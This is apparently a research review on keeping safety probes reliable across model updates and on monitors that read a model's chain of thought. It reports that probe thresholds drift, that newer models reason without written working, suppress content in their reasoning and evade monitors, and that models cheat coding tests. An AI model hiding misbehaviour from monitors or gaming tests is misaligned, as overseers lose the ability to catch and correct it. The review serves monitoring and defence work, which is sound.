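Across the three kinds of quantization, 1.9% of cells had a big drop. These cells provide less evidence than the same number of independent cells would, because the five probes at each layer share their test items and the merged models nearly duplicate the unmerged ones. The fine-tuning rows depend mainly on four training runs per model. But the gap between 2% for quantization and more than 40% for fine-tuning is very large, and Bakker and Louizos found a similar contrast on two sizes of Qwen2.5. Quantization lowered the AUROC of their ordinary probes by 0.002 to 0.036 on average, and fine-tuning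 lowered it by 0.048 to 0.098.

Duan also concludes that QLoRA is the most damaging update. This is less certain, because the QLoRA run used only safety data, while the LoRA figure averages runs on safety, privacy and general instructions. When Bakker and Louizos gave both methods the same refusal data, QLoRA did more damage in some settings and LoRA in others.

The four tasks differed almost as much as the updates did:

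| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Some of this difference comes from the AUROC scale. If scores for harmless and harmful examples both follow normal curves with equal spread, losing 30% of the distance between the curves lowers an AUROC of 0.993 by 0.036 but lowers one of 0.848 by 0.084. The scale doesn't explain all of the difference, because by the same calculation the median changes correspond to losing about a third of the distance for personal information and only about a twelfth for refusal compliance. One likely reason is that some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, and this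 is the information the privacy probes detect.

Refusal probes may not be this stable in general. Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's design on XSTest with their own fine-tuning runs, and their ordinary probes had the losses of 0.048 to 0.098 given above. Those losses are averages, which a few badly affected layers can worsen without much changing the median.

The fine-tuned models still contained the information that the probes had used. When Duan retrained probes on the new activations in 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan calls this representational drift, meaning the model still separates the two kinds of prompt, but along a direction that no longer matches w.

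### A fixed threshold across public releases

A deployed probe also has a threshold, which AUROC does not take into account. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies linear probes trained to detect harmful prompts, keeping both the probe and its threshold fixed when the model is updated. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then ran the same prompts through the new one. They tested 16 updates, all between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of these on a second dataset, giving 18 combinations of update and dataset.

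The table shows eight of them. The second column gives the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

| Update | False positives, after ÷ before | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to Instruct v0.1 | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
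| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference tuning | 1.05 | 0.829 → 0.837 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
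| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, occurred when the Mistral base model was updated to Instruct v0.1. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 cells, so all of these probes were still sound by Duan's criteria.

Suppose a service receives a million harmless prompts a day that resemble the test prompts, along with 1,000 harmful ones. Before the Mistral base update, the probe raises 10,100 false alarms a day and catches 396 harmful prompts. After the update, it raises 151,200 false alarms and catches 791 harmful prompts. The number of alarms to review rises from about 10,500 a day to about 152,000, and the share that are real falls from 3.8% to 0.5%.

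After the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, the probe catches 365 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, down from 738. This change is worse for safety and harder to notice, because false alarms also fall, from about 10,000 a day to roughly 550, which may look like an improvement. This is the only one of the 18 cells in which the false-positive rate fell by half or more, and one case is not enough to estimate how often such a failure happens.

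The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells, although in four of these the range over random splits includes ratios below 2. Eight of the ten came from the study's first phase, where every update started from a base model, one trained only to continue text. The second phase mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, and the rate at least doubled in only two of its nine cells. This suggests that turning a base model into an assistant raises a probe's false-positive rate more than later updates do. But Shire and Kim warn that the phases also differ in prompt format, because in the first they gave the instruction-tuned models raw text without their chat format.

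How the developer reads the activations can change whether a probe's false-positive rate rises or falls after an update. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was updated to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate more than doubled for a probe that averaged over the user's words, but fell by half or more for a probe that read the last position of the formatted prompt. The last-position probe also used a newly chosen layer, so the position may not be the only cause of the difference.

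### Why the order survives and the threshold fails

Suppose an update adds the same constant c to every score. A bad item that scored above a harmless one still does, because

s(bad) + c > s(harmless) + c exactly when s(bad) > s(harmless)

So AUROC stays the same, but the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold T changes:

new false-positive rate = P(s(harmless) + c ≥ T) = P(s(harmless) ≥ T − c)

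Adding c to the scores therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold by c. If the scores for harmless inputs follow a normal curve, the false-positive rate changes as follows.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 1% | 5% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| +1 | 9.2% | 26% |

The same shift multiplies a 1% false-alarm rate by more than it multiplies a 5% rate. Consistent with this, when Shire and Kim repeated the test with a 5% limit, the rate at least doubled in five cells instead of ten. But a looser limit is not safer, because the same shift adds more false alarms in total.

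An update produces such a constant when it moves every activation vector by roughly the same vector d. Every score then changes by about w · d, so only movement along w affects the scores. With w = (1, 0), adding (0, 5) to every activation vector changes no score, while adding (0.5, 0) raises every score by 0.5.

A model's internals can change a great deal without harming a probe's AUROC. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained XSTest probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on text from its stronger model, R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

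If rotation alone reduced the separation between the classes, a frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of that separation after a rotation of θ, or 87% at 30°. On the reasoning models, the angles predicted 82% to 86%, but Tsatsos measured 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores. At their default threshold, the probes still raised more false alarms on the reasoning models, where they flagged 38% to 68% of a second set of harmless but alarming prompts, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

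The kind of fine-tuning seems to influence which way the scores move. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after general training and 21 times after safety training. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. Each figure comes from one training run, so this is only a plausible explanation. Still, a probe for harmful requests may need a new threshold most urgently after safety updates.

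### The mean-and-spread model

Updates can also stretch or squeeze the scores. With no shift at all, a standard deviation 1.5 times as large would raise a 1% false-positive rate to about 6%. Shire and Kim tested whether shift and spread together account for the changes. If the harmless scores had mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, each old score s becomes

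s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of these adjusted scores at or above T. In the second phase, for which predictions were recorded in advance, the predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 cells, though the rate had changed little in many of them. In the 22 cells where it had changed noticeably, the prediction was that close in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that allowed only a shift, so the change in spread matters. The method can only explain a change after the fact, because it takes μ₁ and σ₁ from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it predicts.

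A developer can turn the same idea into a check that needs no new labels. The developer runs the stored harmless prompts that originally set the threshold through the new model, computes the new mean and standard deviation, and calculates

estimated change = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Z follows the standard normal curve. The check raises a warning if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, suppose the old scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with T = 2.33, and the new ones have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 1.2. The estimated rate rises from 1% to about 5.4%, so the developer gets a warning.

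Shire and Kim scored this check on 156 cells from the first phase, one for each layer they examined. They called a cell damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells passed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change in the false-positive rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count of stored harmless prompts above T | 0.936 | 0.886 |
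| General test for any change in the scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |
| AUROC rule (a fall of 0.05, or AUROC below 0.70) | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The AUROC rule was bound to do badly here because damage is defined in terms of false positives, which depend on the threshold, and the rule ignores the threshold. The table includes it because a developer might rely on it. The direct count did about as well as the estimate, so the normal curve adds little for a developer who can score the stored prompts. The general test flagged slightly more of the damaged cells, but it also flagged almost half of the undamaged ones.

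### Realigning activations or resetting the threshold

The two studies recommend different repairs, and Duan favours realignment. The developer runs unlabelled prompts through both the old and the new model, fits a matrix A that turns the new activations x back into the old ones, and gives A · x to the frozen probe. Of the 216 cells in Duan's repair test, 111 needed a repair, and realignment worked in all 111. Matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so a real match between the models accounts for the recovery.

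Under Duan's lenient rule, a probe counts as repaired if realignment recovers half of the lost AUROC or brings the AUROC above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.85 to 0.65 would therefore count as repaired at 0.71. Most probes did much better than the rule required. The privacy probes had an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Shire and Kim tried realignment on their 18 cells and nine fine-tuned models, with the threshold still frozen. They fitted the matrix in two ways because Duan does not specify a method. With ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large coefficients, the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With the Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13. AUROC was high both before and after realignment.

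Resetting the threshold worked better for this purpose. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts on the new model and moved T so that the probe again flagged 1% of them. In each of the nine first-phase cells, the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts was between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Results were less exact in a smaller test in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), which used only 100 harmless prompts and a 5% target. False-positive rates on new prompts ranged from 4% to 9%. Only about five of the 100 prompts lie above such a threshold, so misses of this size are not surprising.

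Resetting the threshold also shows how much of an apparent gain in detection came from allowing more false alarms. For the Mistral base update, the true-positive rate rose from 0.396 to 0.791 with the old threshold, but was 0.351 with the new one.

The studies' recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they address different failures. Duan's privacy probes no longer ranked the items correctly, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Shire and Kim's probes still ranked items correctly but needed a new threshold. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore still measure its false-positive rate and reset the threshold if necessary.

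Both repairs need suitable prompts. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study, *The Base Case*, in which resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as the original ones. A developer without stored prompts could instead keep flagging the same share of live traffic. This worked while 1% of prompts were harmful, but when that share rose to 5%, the new threshold was so high that the probes in most cells caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

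A third repair updates the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to rescale each activation. Updating them with a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate to 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. With mostly harmless traffic, the rate was 4.7 to 24 times the target, probably because the original mean lay between the two classes. The mean of harmless prompts alone lies further from the harmful side, so subtracting it raises every score.

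### Probes across training checkpoints

Studies of successive versions of one model support the idea that the first stage of instruction training matters most. In the OLMo-2 series, the false-positive rate of a frozen probe rose almost sixfold at supervised fine-tuning, then changed by only 5% to 6% at each of the next two stages. The first step also switched the prompts from raw text to a chat format, which may account for part of the jump. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used the same method on all four of these checkpoints, training new probes on each. The probes' accuracy at recovering information given earlier in the prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

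A frozen probe can fall behind without getting worse, because new probes trained on the updated model can do better. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes for truth on checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Their error fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released base model, and fell again after instruction training. In Tsatsos's study, the frozen probe for Qwen2.5-14B gained 0.027 AUROC when applied to the chat model, but a probe trained on the chat model scored another 0.025 higher.

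### Rankings made before an update

Neither Duan nor Shire and Kim ranked rival detectors for the same task. Duan's privacy probes lost more performance than the refusal probes, but this doesn't help a developer choose between two privacy detectors. Shire and Kim repeated their first phase with small neural networks instead of linear probes, and the false-positive rates changed by similar factors. However, they did not report which design caught more harmful prompts at the same false-positive rate.

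Their results imply that a ranking at a fixed threshold can reverse while the ranking by AUROC stays the same. Suppose a text classifier catches 60% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 catches 73.8%, so the developer deploys the probe. After the update to v0.2, the probe catches only 36.5%, while the classifier still catches 60% because its input has not changed. Resetting the probe's threshold would probably restore much of its lead, since its AUROC barely fell. When the Mistral base model is updated, the probe's catch rate rises from 39.6% to 79.1%, which puts it ahead of the classifier, but only by flagging 15% of harmless prompts.

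An update can also affect two probes on the same model differently. In the first phase, Shire and Kim found layers where the false-positive rate rose much more than at the layer they had selected. For one extra update, from the Mistral base model v0.1 to v0.2, the rate stayed the same at the selected layer but nearly tripled at another. A developer who had chosen between those layers based on a small difference in AUROC would have had no warning that the update would affect them so differently.

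Bakker and Louizos come closest to a direct comparison because they tested three probe designs under the same fine-tuning on the same task. A standard probe takes the activations as input. An anchored probe takes the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts, using one layer in the local version and combining six in the global version. The table gives the range of average AUROC losses over four fine-tuning settings.

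| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Local anchored | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Global anchored | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |

The global probe had an AUROC of at least 0.993 before the updates and lost the least on both models, so a developer who chose it beforehand would still have had a good detector afterward. Its advantage may come partly from using six layers, as the comparison has no six-layer standard probe to rule this out. In every setting, the local probe lost less than the standard one on the 3B model and more on the 7B model, so testing on one model size would have given the wrong ranking of these two probes for the other.

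Probes that predict a model's benchmark performance show a similar difference between designs. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained two designs on early checkpoints and tested them on later ones. One continued to perform well, while the other's score fell from 0.67 to as low as 0.56.

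## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A model update can shift a probe's scores by changing the activations the probe reads. It can also change what the model writes in its chain of thought, which many monitors of AI agents depend on. Developers now commonly have one language model review another's actions, reasoning, or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable.

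Monitorability therefore depends on both the monitor and the monitored model. In the invented example below, one monitor reads the model's chain of thought and the other reads only its actions. Higher scores are better.

| Monitored model | Reasoning effort | Reasoning monitor | Action monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Low | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Newer | Low | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Older | High | 0.75 | 0.45 |
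| Newer | High | 0.80 | 0.40 |

More reasoning effort makes the reasoning monitor more accurate on both models. It also reverses the models' ranking, because the older model is easier for that monitor at low effort and the newer one is easier at high effort. The reasoning monitor ranks first in every row, so the developer should choose it in every case. Much of the recent evidence is about how accurate monitors are or how models rank, and neither shows which monitor is better.

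### Legibility and coverage

A monitor gets little from reasoning that is unreadable or incomplete. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured both problems in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the written reasoning. Coverage is whether it contains every step the person would need to reach the model's answer. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades each from 0 to 4. Reasoning in a different language from the prompt scores 0 for legibility but can still score 4 for coverage if a translation would contain every step.

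To check the judge, Emmons and colleagues damaged good examples of reasoning. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense lowered legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Removing steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high. They then graded five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle benchmarks, using only the questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
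|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Three of the ten pairs of models swap order between the two columns (τ = 0.4). This matters little in practice, since the models in each of those pairs differ by at most 1.5 percentage points on both measures. Emmons and colleagues consider most of the differences negligible.

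The test included neither misbehaviour nor a monitor to detect it, so its high scores don't show how many harmful actions a reasoning monitor would detect, or whether it would beat an action monitor. Emmons and colleagues present the two measures as a way to track a model's default behaviour that takes few resources, for use alongside tests against models that try to evade detection.

### Testing monitors on known cases

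Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured detection directly, using three types of test:

- An intervention test changes the model's input in a controlled way, for example by adding a hint that points to one answer. The monitor must detect the effect of the change on the model.
- A process test uses problems with known routes to a solution. The monitor must tell whether the model took such a route.
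- An outcome-property test asks the monitor about a property of the model's output, such as whether a program was written to trick its tests instead of solving the task.

Intervention tests are vulnerable to noise because a model that samples its answers may change its answer after a hint by chance. Guan and colleagues (2026) added a "cross-fit" filter to make the estimates less sensitive to these chance changes when they released most of their datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Cross-fitting generally means selecting cases with one part of the data and measuring results on another, so that a chance change that gets a case selected doesn't also count in the results.

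The score, called g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-negative rate is one minus the false-positive rate. A monitor that flags everything has a g-mean² of 0, and one that tosses a coin has 0.25. Unlike balanced accuracy, g-mean² penalises a large gap between the true-positive and true-negative rates. A monitor with rates of 0.95 and 0.45 has the same balanced accuracy as one with 0.70 for both, but its g-mean² is 0.43 instead of 0.49.

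The score can still rank the wrong monitor higher for a developer who needs few false alarms. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate scores 0.79. A monitor that catches 90% at a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.81, although it raises ten times as many false alarms.

### Reasoning, actions and answers

Guan and colleagues found that reasoning monitors beat action monitors in practical settings. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, says reading the chain of thought could be "far more effective" than watching actions and outputs alone.

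How much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning depends on the kind of test. If a hint leads a model to answer "B", the answer looks the same as it would if the model had worked it out, so a monitor that sees only the answer has almost no evidence of the hint's influence. But when a model writes code that passes its tests by cheating, the code itself may contain evidence. An average that includes many intervention tests, such as the one with the hint, will therefore overstate how well reasoning monitors would do at reviewing code.

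Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model at high reasoning effort could match the capability of a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computation in total. The ranking of models by monitorability therefore depends on how long each one reasons. If a developer compares two models at their default settings, the result may reflect the settings as much as the models.

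A weak monitor also caught more when it was given more computation for each case. The gain was larger if it could read the chain of thought, so the extra computation widened the reasoning monitor's lead.

The lead could still disappear if a newer version's reasoning reveals less. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 cases, and its actions reveal this in 50. If the older version's reasoning reveals 90 cases and the newer version's only 30, a monitor that reads only reasoning would go from well ahead of an action monitor to well behind it, assuming equal false-positive rates. A monitor that reads both should still catch at least the 50 cases visible in the actions, unless innocent-sounding reasoning leads it to dismiss suspicious actions. The lie-detection judge described earlier usually ranked first but came last on four models that wrote no reasoning, which shows how much a monitor's rank can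 depend on that text.

### Hard problems without written working

Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without any written working, and measured difficulty by the estimated time a student strong in competition mathematics would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to ifeng Tech's news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

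This weakens an assumption behind the legibility and coverage measures. Emmons and colleagues chose hard tasks so that a model would have to write out its reasoning to solve them. If it doesn't have to, the text may be a justification written after the fact. A 20-minute problem would have been hard enough for the earlier models but may not be for Astra. Astra could still write a clear and complete solution and score highly on both measures, even if it didn't need the text to find the answer.

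The result shows that a model can do more work that doesn't appear in the reasoning a monitor reads, which is a reason to expect the monitor to catch less. But it doesn't measure any monitor's accuracy. It is also about mathematics, and planning a harmful action may draw on different abilities.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that this ability improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity here measures how well a model predicts text in general, whereas the hallucination detectors discussed earlier use it to score a single answer. Developers already try to lower perplexity in pretraining, so they can make a model harder to monitor without intending to.

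In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this correlation and asks all frontier developers to publish their own figures. draganover also cites a report that Astra passes text through the same layers repeatedly, which could let it do more reasoning before it writes anything. If so, lower perplexity may not be the only reason for the jump from six minutes to 40.

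The companies' own tests had similar results. ifeng Tech reports that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning markedly less monitorable than that of earlier models, and that Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline for Gemini 4 Argon. These results show that monitoring became less accurate from one version to the next, but not that detectors changed rank. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers adversarial and non-adversarial conditions separately, so readers can check whether a difference between models holds in both.

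AISI found that recent models also evade action monitors more often than earlier models did, so a decline in reasoning monitors doesn't imply that action monitors now outperform them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

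### Control over the chain of thought

Wang, Low and colleagues also studied controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what to write in its reasoning. Researchers use it as an indirect measure of a model's ability to evade monitors, because deliberate evasion is hard to elicit in a test. A model that can leave a word out of its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out signs of misbehaviour.

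Controllability has risen sharply between versions. Forkast reports 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same reasoning length. Matching the length matters because, as OpenAI reported in March 2026, controllability falls quickly as models reason for longer. Similarly, when AISI asked models to omit particular content, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

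The effect of training is less clear. In March, OpenAI found that controllability fell with more post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues found that controllability can rise with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results, or with training on text that other models wrote. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards, but a developer can't assume that more post-training always raises or always lowers controllability. Monitorability may respond differently, since Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced it, even in the largest models they studied.

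Whether a controllable model is harder to monitor depends on the kind of control. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) scored twelve models on eight instructions. Two were to suppress something, such as a given word, three were to add something, such as a number before each sentence, and three were to change the style, such as by writing in capitals. The table shows how closely the models' ranks agreed across instructions.

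| Instructions compared | Mean Spearman correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and style, with one another | 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.88 |
| The two suppression instructions | 0.74 | – |
| Suppression with addition or style | −0.29 | −0.66 to 0.05 |

Models that were good at adding text or changing style tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out. An average over all eight instructions would hide this.

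Van Deventer and colleagues then compared controllability with monitorability on six of the evaluations by Guan and colleagues, covering all three types of test. Models that followed addition and style instructions well were mostly easier to monitor. Models that followed suppression instructions well were often harder to monitor, but not on every evaluation. With only twelve models, a correlation must be larger than about 0.59 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so many of the individual correlations could be due to chance. The contrast between suppression and the other instructions is stronger evidence than any single correlation.

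The study shows that the ranking of models by controllability can change with the instruction, and that these rankings relate to monitorability in different ways. It does not compare reasoning monitors with action monitors. Its findings also make the rise from 16.1% to 60.9% harder to interpret, because a single percentage doesn't show how much of the gain is in suppression. AISI asked models to leave content out, so its test is more informative about suppression.

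Controllability scores also depend on decoding. Qwen3-32B begins its reasoning with "Okay" almost every time, which breaks an instruction to write in capitals. When Van Deventer and colleagues blocked its two usual opening words, its average compliance over the eight instructions rose from 0.078 to 0.254. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it to 0.490. A low score may therefore partly reflect a habitual first word, so it may not show that a model can't control its reasoning. The two changes had less effect on suppression, the kind of control most often linked to lower monitorability.

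Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. The reward needs no labels or monitor. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after earlier training. In models without this problem, it helped both reasoning monitors and activation probes predict unsafe responses. One kind of detector can gain more than the other, so a developer who adds this stage should compare them again afterwards.

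## Choosing a monitor before deployment

A developer choosing a monitor usually has several candidate detectors, a few hundred labelled examples and some published rankings from other configurations. The rankings can suggest which detectors to try, but choosing among those detectors requires a comparison precise enough to distinguish a real difference from chance.

### Telling a reversal from noise

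Comparisons are most precise when both detectors score the same items. A sample with unusually many difficult items lowers both scores but has less effect on the difference between them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of such a paired difference for two language models, and the same formula works for the detection rates of two detectors:

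standard error = √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two results on item i, d̄ is the average difference, and n is the number of items. Suppose detector A catches 70 of 100 bad items and detector B catches 62. They disagree on ten items, of which A catches nine and B catches one. If the developer treats the results as separate samples, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −5 to 21 percentage points. The paired interval runs from 2 to 14 points, so A's lead is probably real.

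AUROC has no value for a single item, so the developer has to estimate its uncertainty by resampling:

1. Draw items at random from the test set, with replacement, until the draw is as large as the original set.
2. Compute both detectors' AUROCs on this one draw and subtract.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) compares language models in this way, using the same 1,000 draws for every model. The developer should do this in each configuration and also compute an interval for the change in the lead between configurations. If two configurations share the same questions, as in a test of two temperatures, each draw should use the same questions in both. If the datasets differ, the developer should draw from each separately.

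The interval for the change in one monitor's lead over another may exclude zero even if their order stays the same, as when the lead shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02. To establish a reversal, the developer needs a separate interval for the lead in each configuration, one entirely above zero and the other entirely below.

If a detector leads clearly in one configuration but not in another, that is also weak evidence that its lead changed. Gao compared a text classifier with a combination of that classifier and a probe, on messages that may describe high-stakes situations. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, the combination detected 26.5 percentage points more of the high-stakes messages than the classifier alone (95% interval 15.3 to 42.7). At 10%, it detected 7.6 points more (−1.9 to 22.1). Only the first interval excludes zero, but the two overlap, so judging whether the lead changed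 requires an interval for the difference between the two leads.

Resampling must keep related items together. If a test contains ten answers to each question, the developer should resample the questions and keep all ten answers with each. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this because treating repeated answers as independent makes the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

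Comparing many detectors also produces some statistically significant differences by chance. With sixteen equally good detectors, about six of the 120 pairs would differ at the 5% level. *evalci* corrects for this across every pair, including those a developer might not have reported.

Probes add another source of noise because their training results depend on random starting values. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on validation data, and used resampling to estimate how often one design's best version would beat another's. The design they selected beat a simple linear probe every time. It beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search, only 51% of the time, so the comparison gave almost no basis for choosing between those two.

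### The winner's score is too high

Even a careful test overstates the performance of the detector that comes first. Each measured score depends partly on chance, and picking the highest favours detectors whose scores chance raised on this sample. The overstatement is largest when the test is small and many candidates are nearly equal.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this on 14 benchmarks that rank language models. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, ranked the models on one half, and scored the winner again on the other. The gap between the winner's two scores averaged 2.38 percentage points. Full benchmarks are still biased, but half-sized ones have about 1.4 times as much bias. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% should be 78.3%. They also put 13 of its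 173 entries in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the test.

To correct the winner's score, they repeatedly draw a smaller random set of tasks and record how far each set's top scorer exceeds its own score on the full benchmark. They rescale the average excess for the size of the set and subtract it from the winner's score. In the half-split test, this reduced the average gap to 0.73 points. The method is designed for scores averaged over tasks, such as a detection rate, so it doesn't apply directly to AUROC.

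Developers can use held-out data to choose a monitor by any measure. They compare the candidates on one part of the labelled data, then score only the winner on the rest, so luck in the first part can't inflate the second score. Kramár and colleagues made their split stricter by using different kinds of harmless traffic in the two parts. Their validation set had only prompts unrelated to coding, and their test set had only coding prompts, so a probe could not do well by fitting only one kind of traffic.

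Testing the chosen monitor on held-out data corrects the estimate of its performance, but it doesn't correct a poor choice of monitor. For example, the deception probe that scored highest of 16 on one half of a dataset also scored highest on the other half less than half the time. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that the best version of a probe on the test data often did much better there than the version they had picked using validation data. A larger test improves both the estimate and the choice, but slowly. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the expected overestimate of the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks.

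A held-out test also can't correct for a difference between the test data and the deployment. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example where the chosen option looks nearly perfect after sample splitting but achieves nothing, because choosing it shifts the data away from where the model was accurate. A monitor could fail in a similar way if attackers learn which detector is in use and change their attacks.

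### Choosing for more than one configuration

A developer may not yet know which model the monitor will be used on, or may expect to switch models. In OpenHalDet, which refits its detectors for each model, three of the 16 detectors came first on at least one model. The table gives the question-answering AUROCs that Li and colleagues report for those three. Regret is the gap between a detector's AUROC and the highest AUROC among all 16 detectors on the same model.

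| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Mean | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.820 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.710 | 0.073 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 | 0.780 | 0.740 | 0.043 |
| MIND | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.754 | 0.055 |

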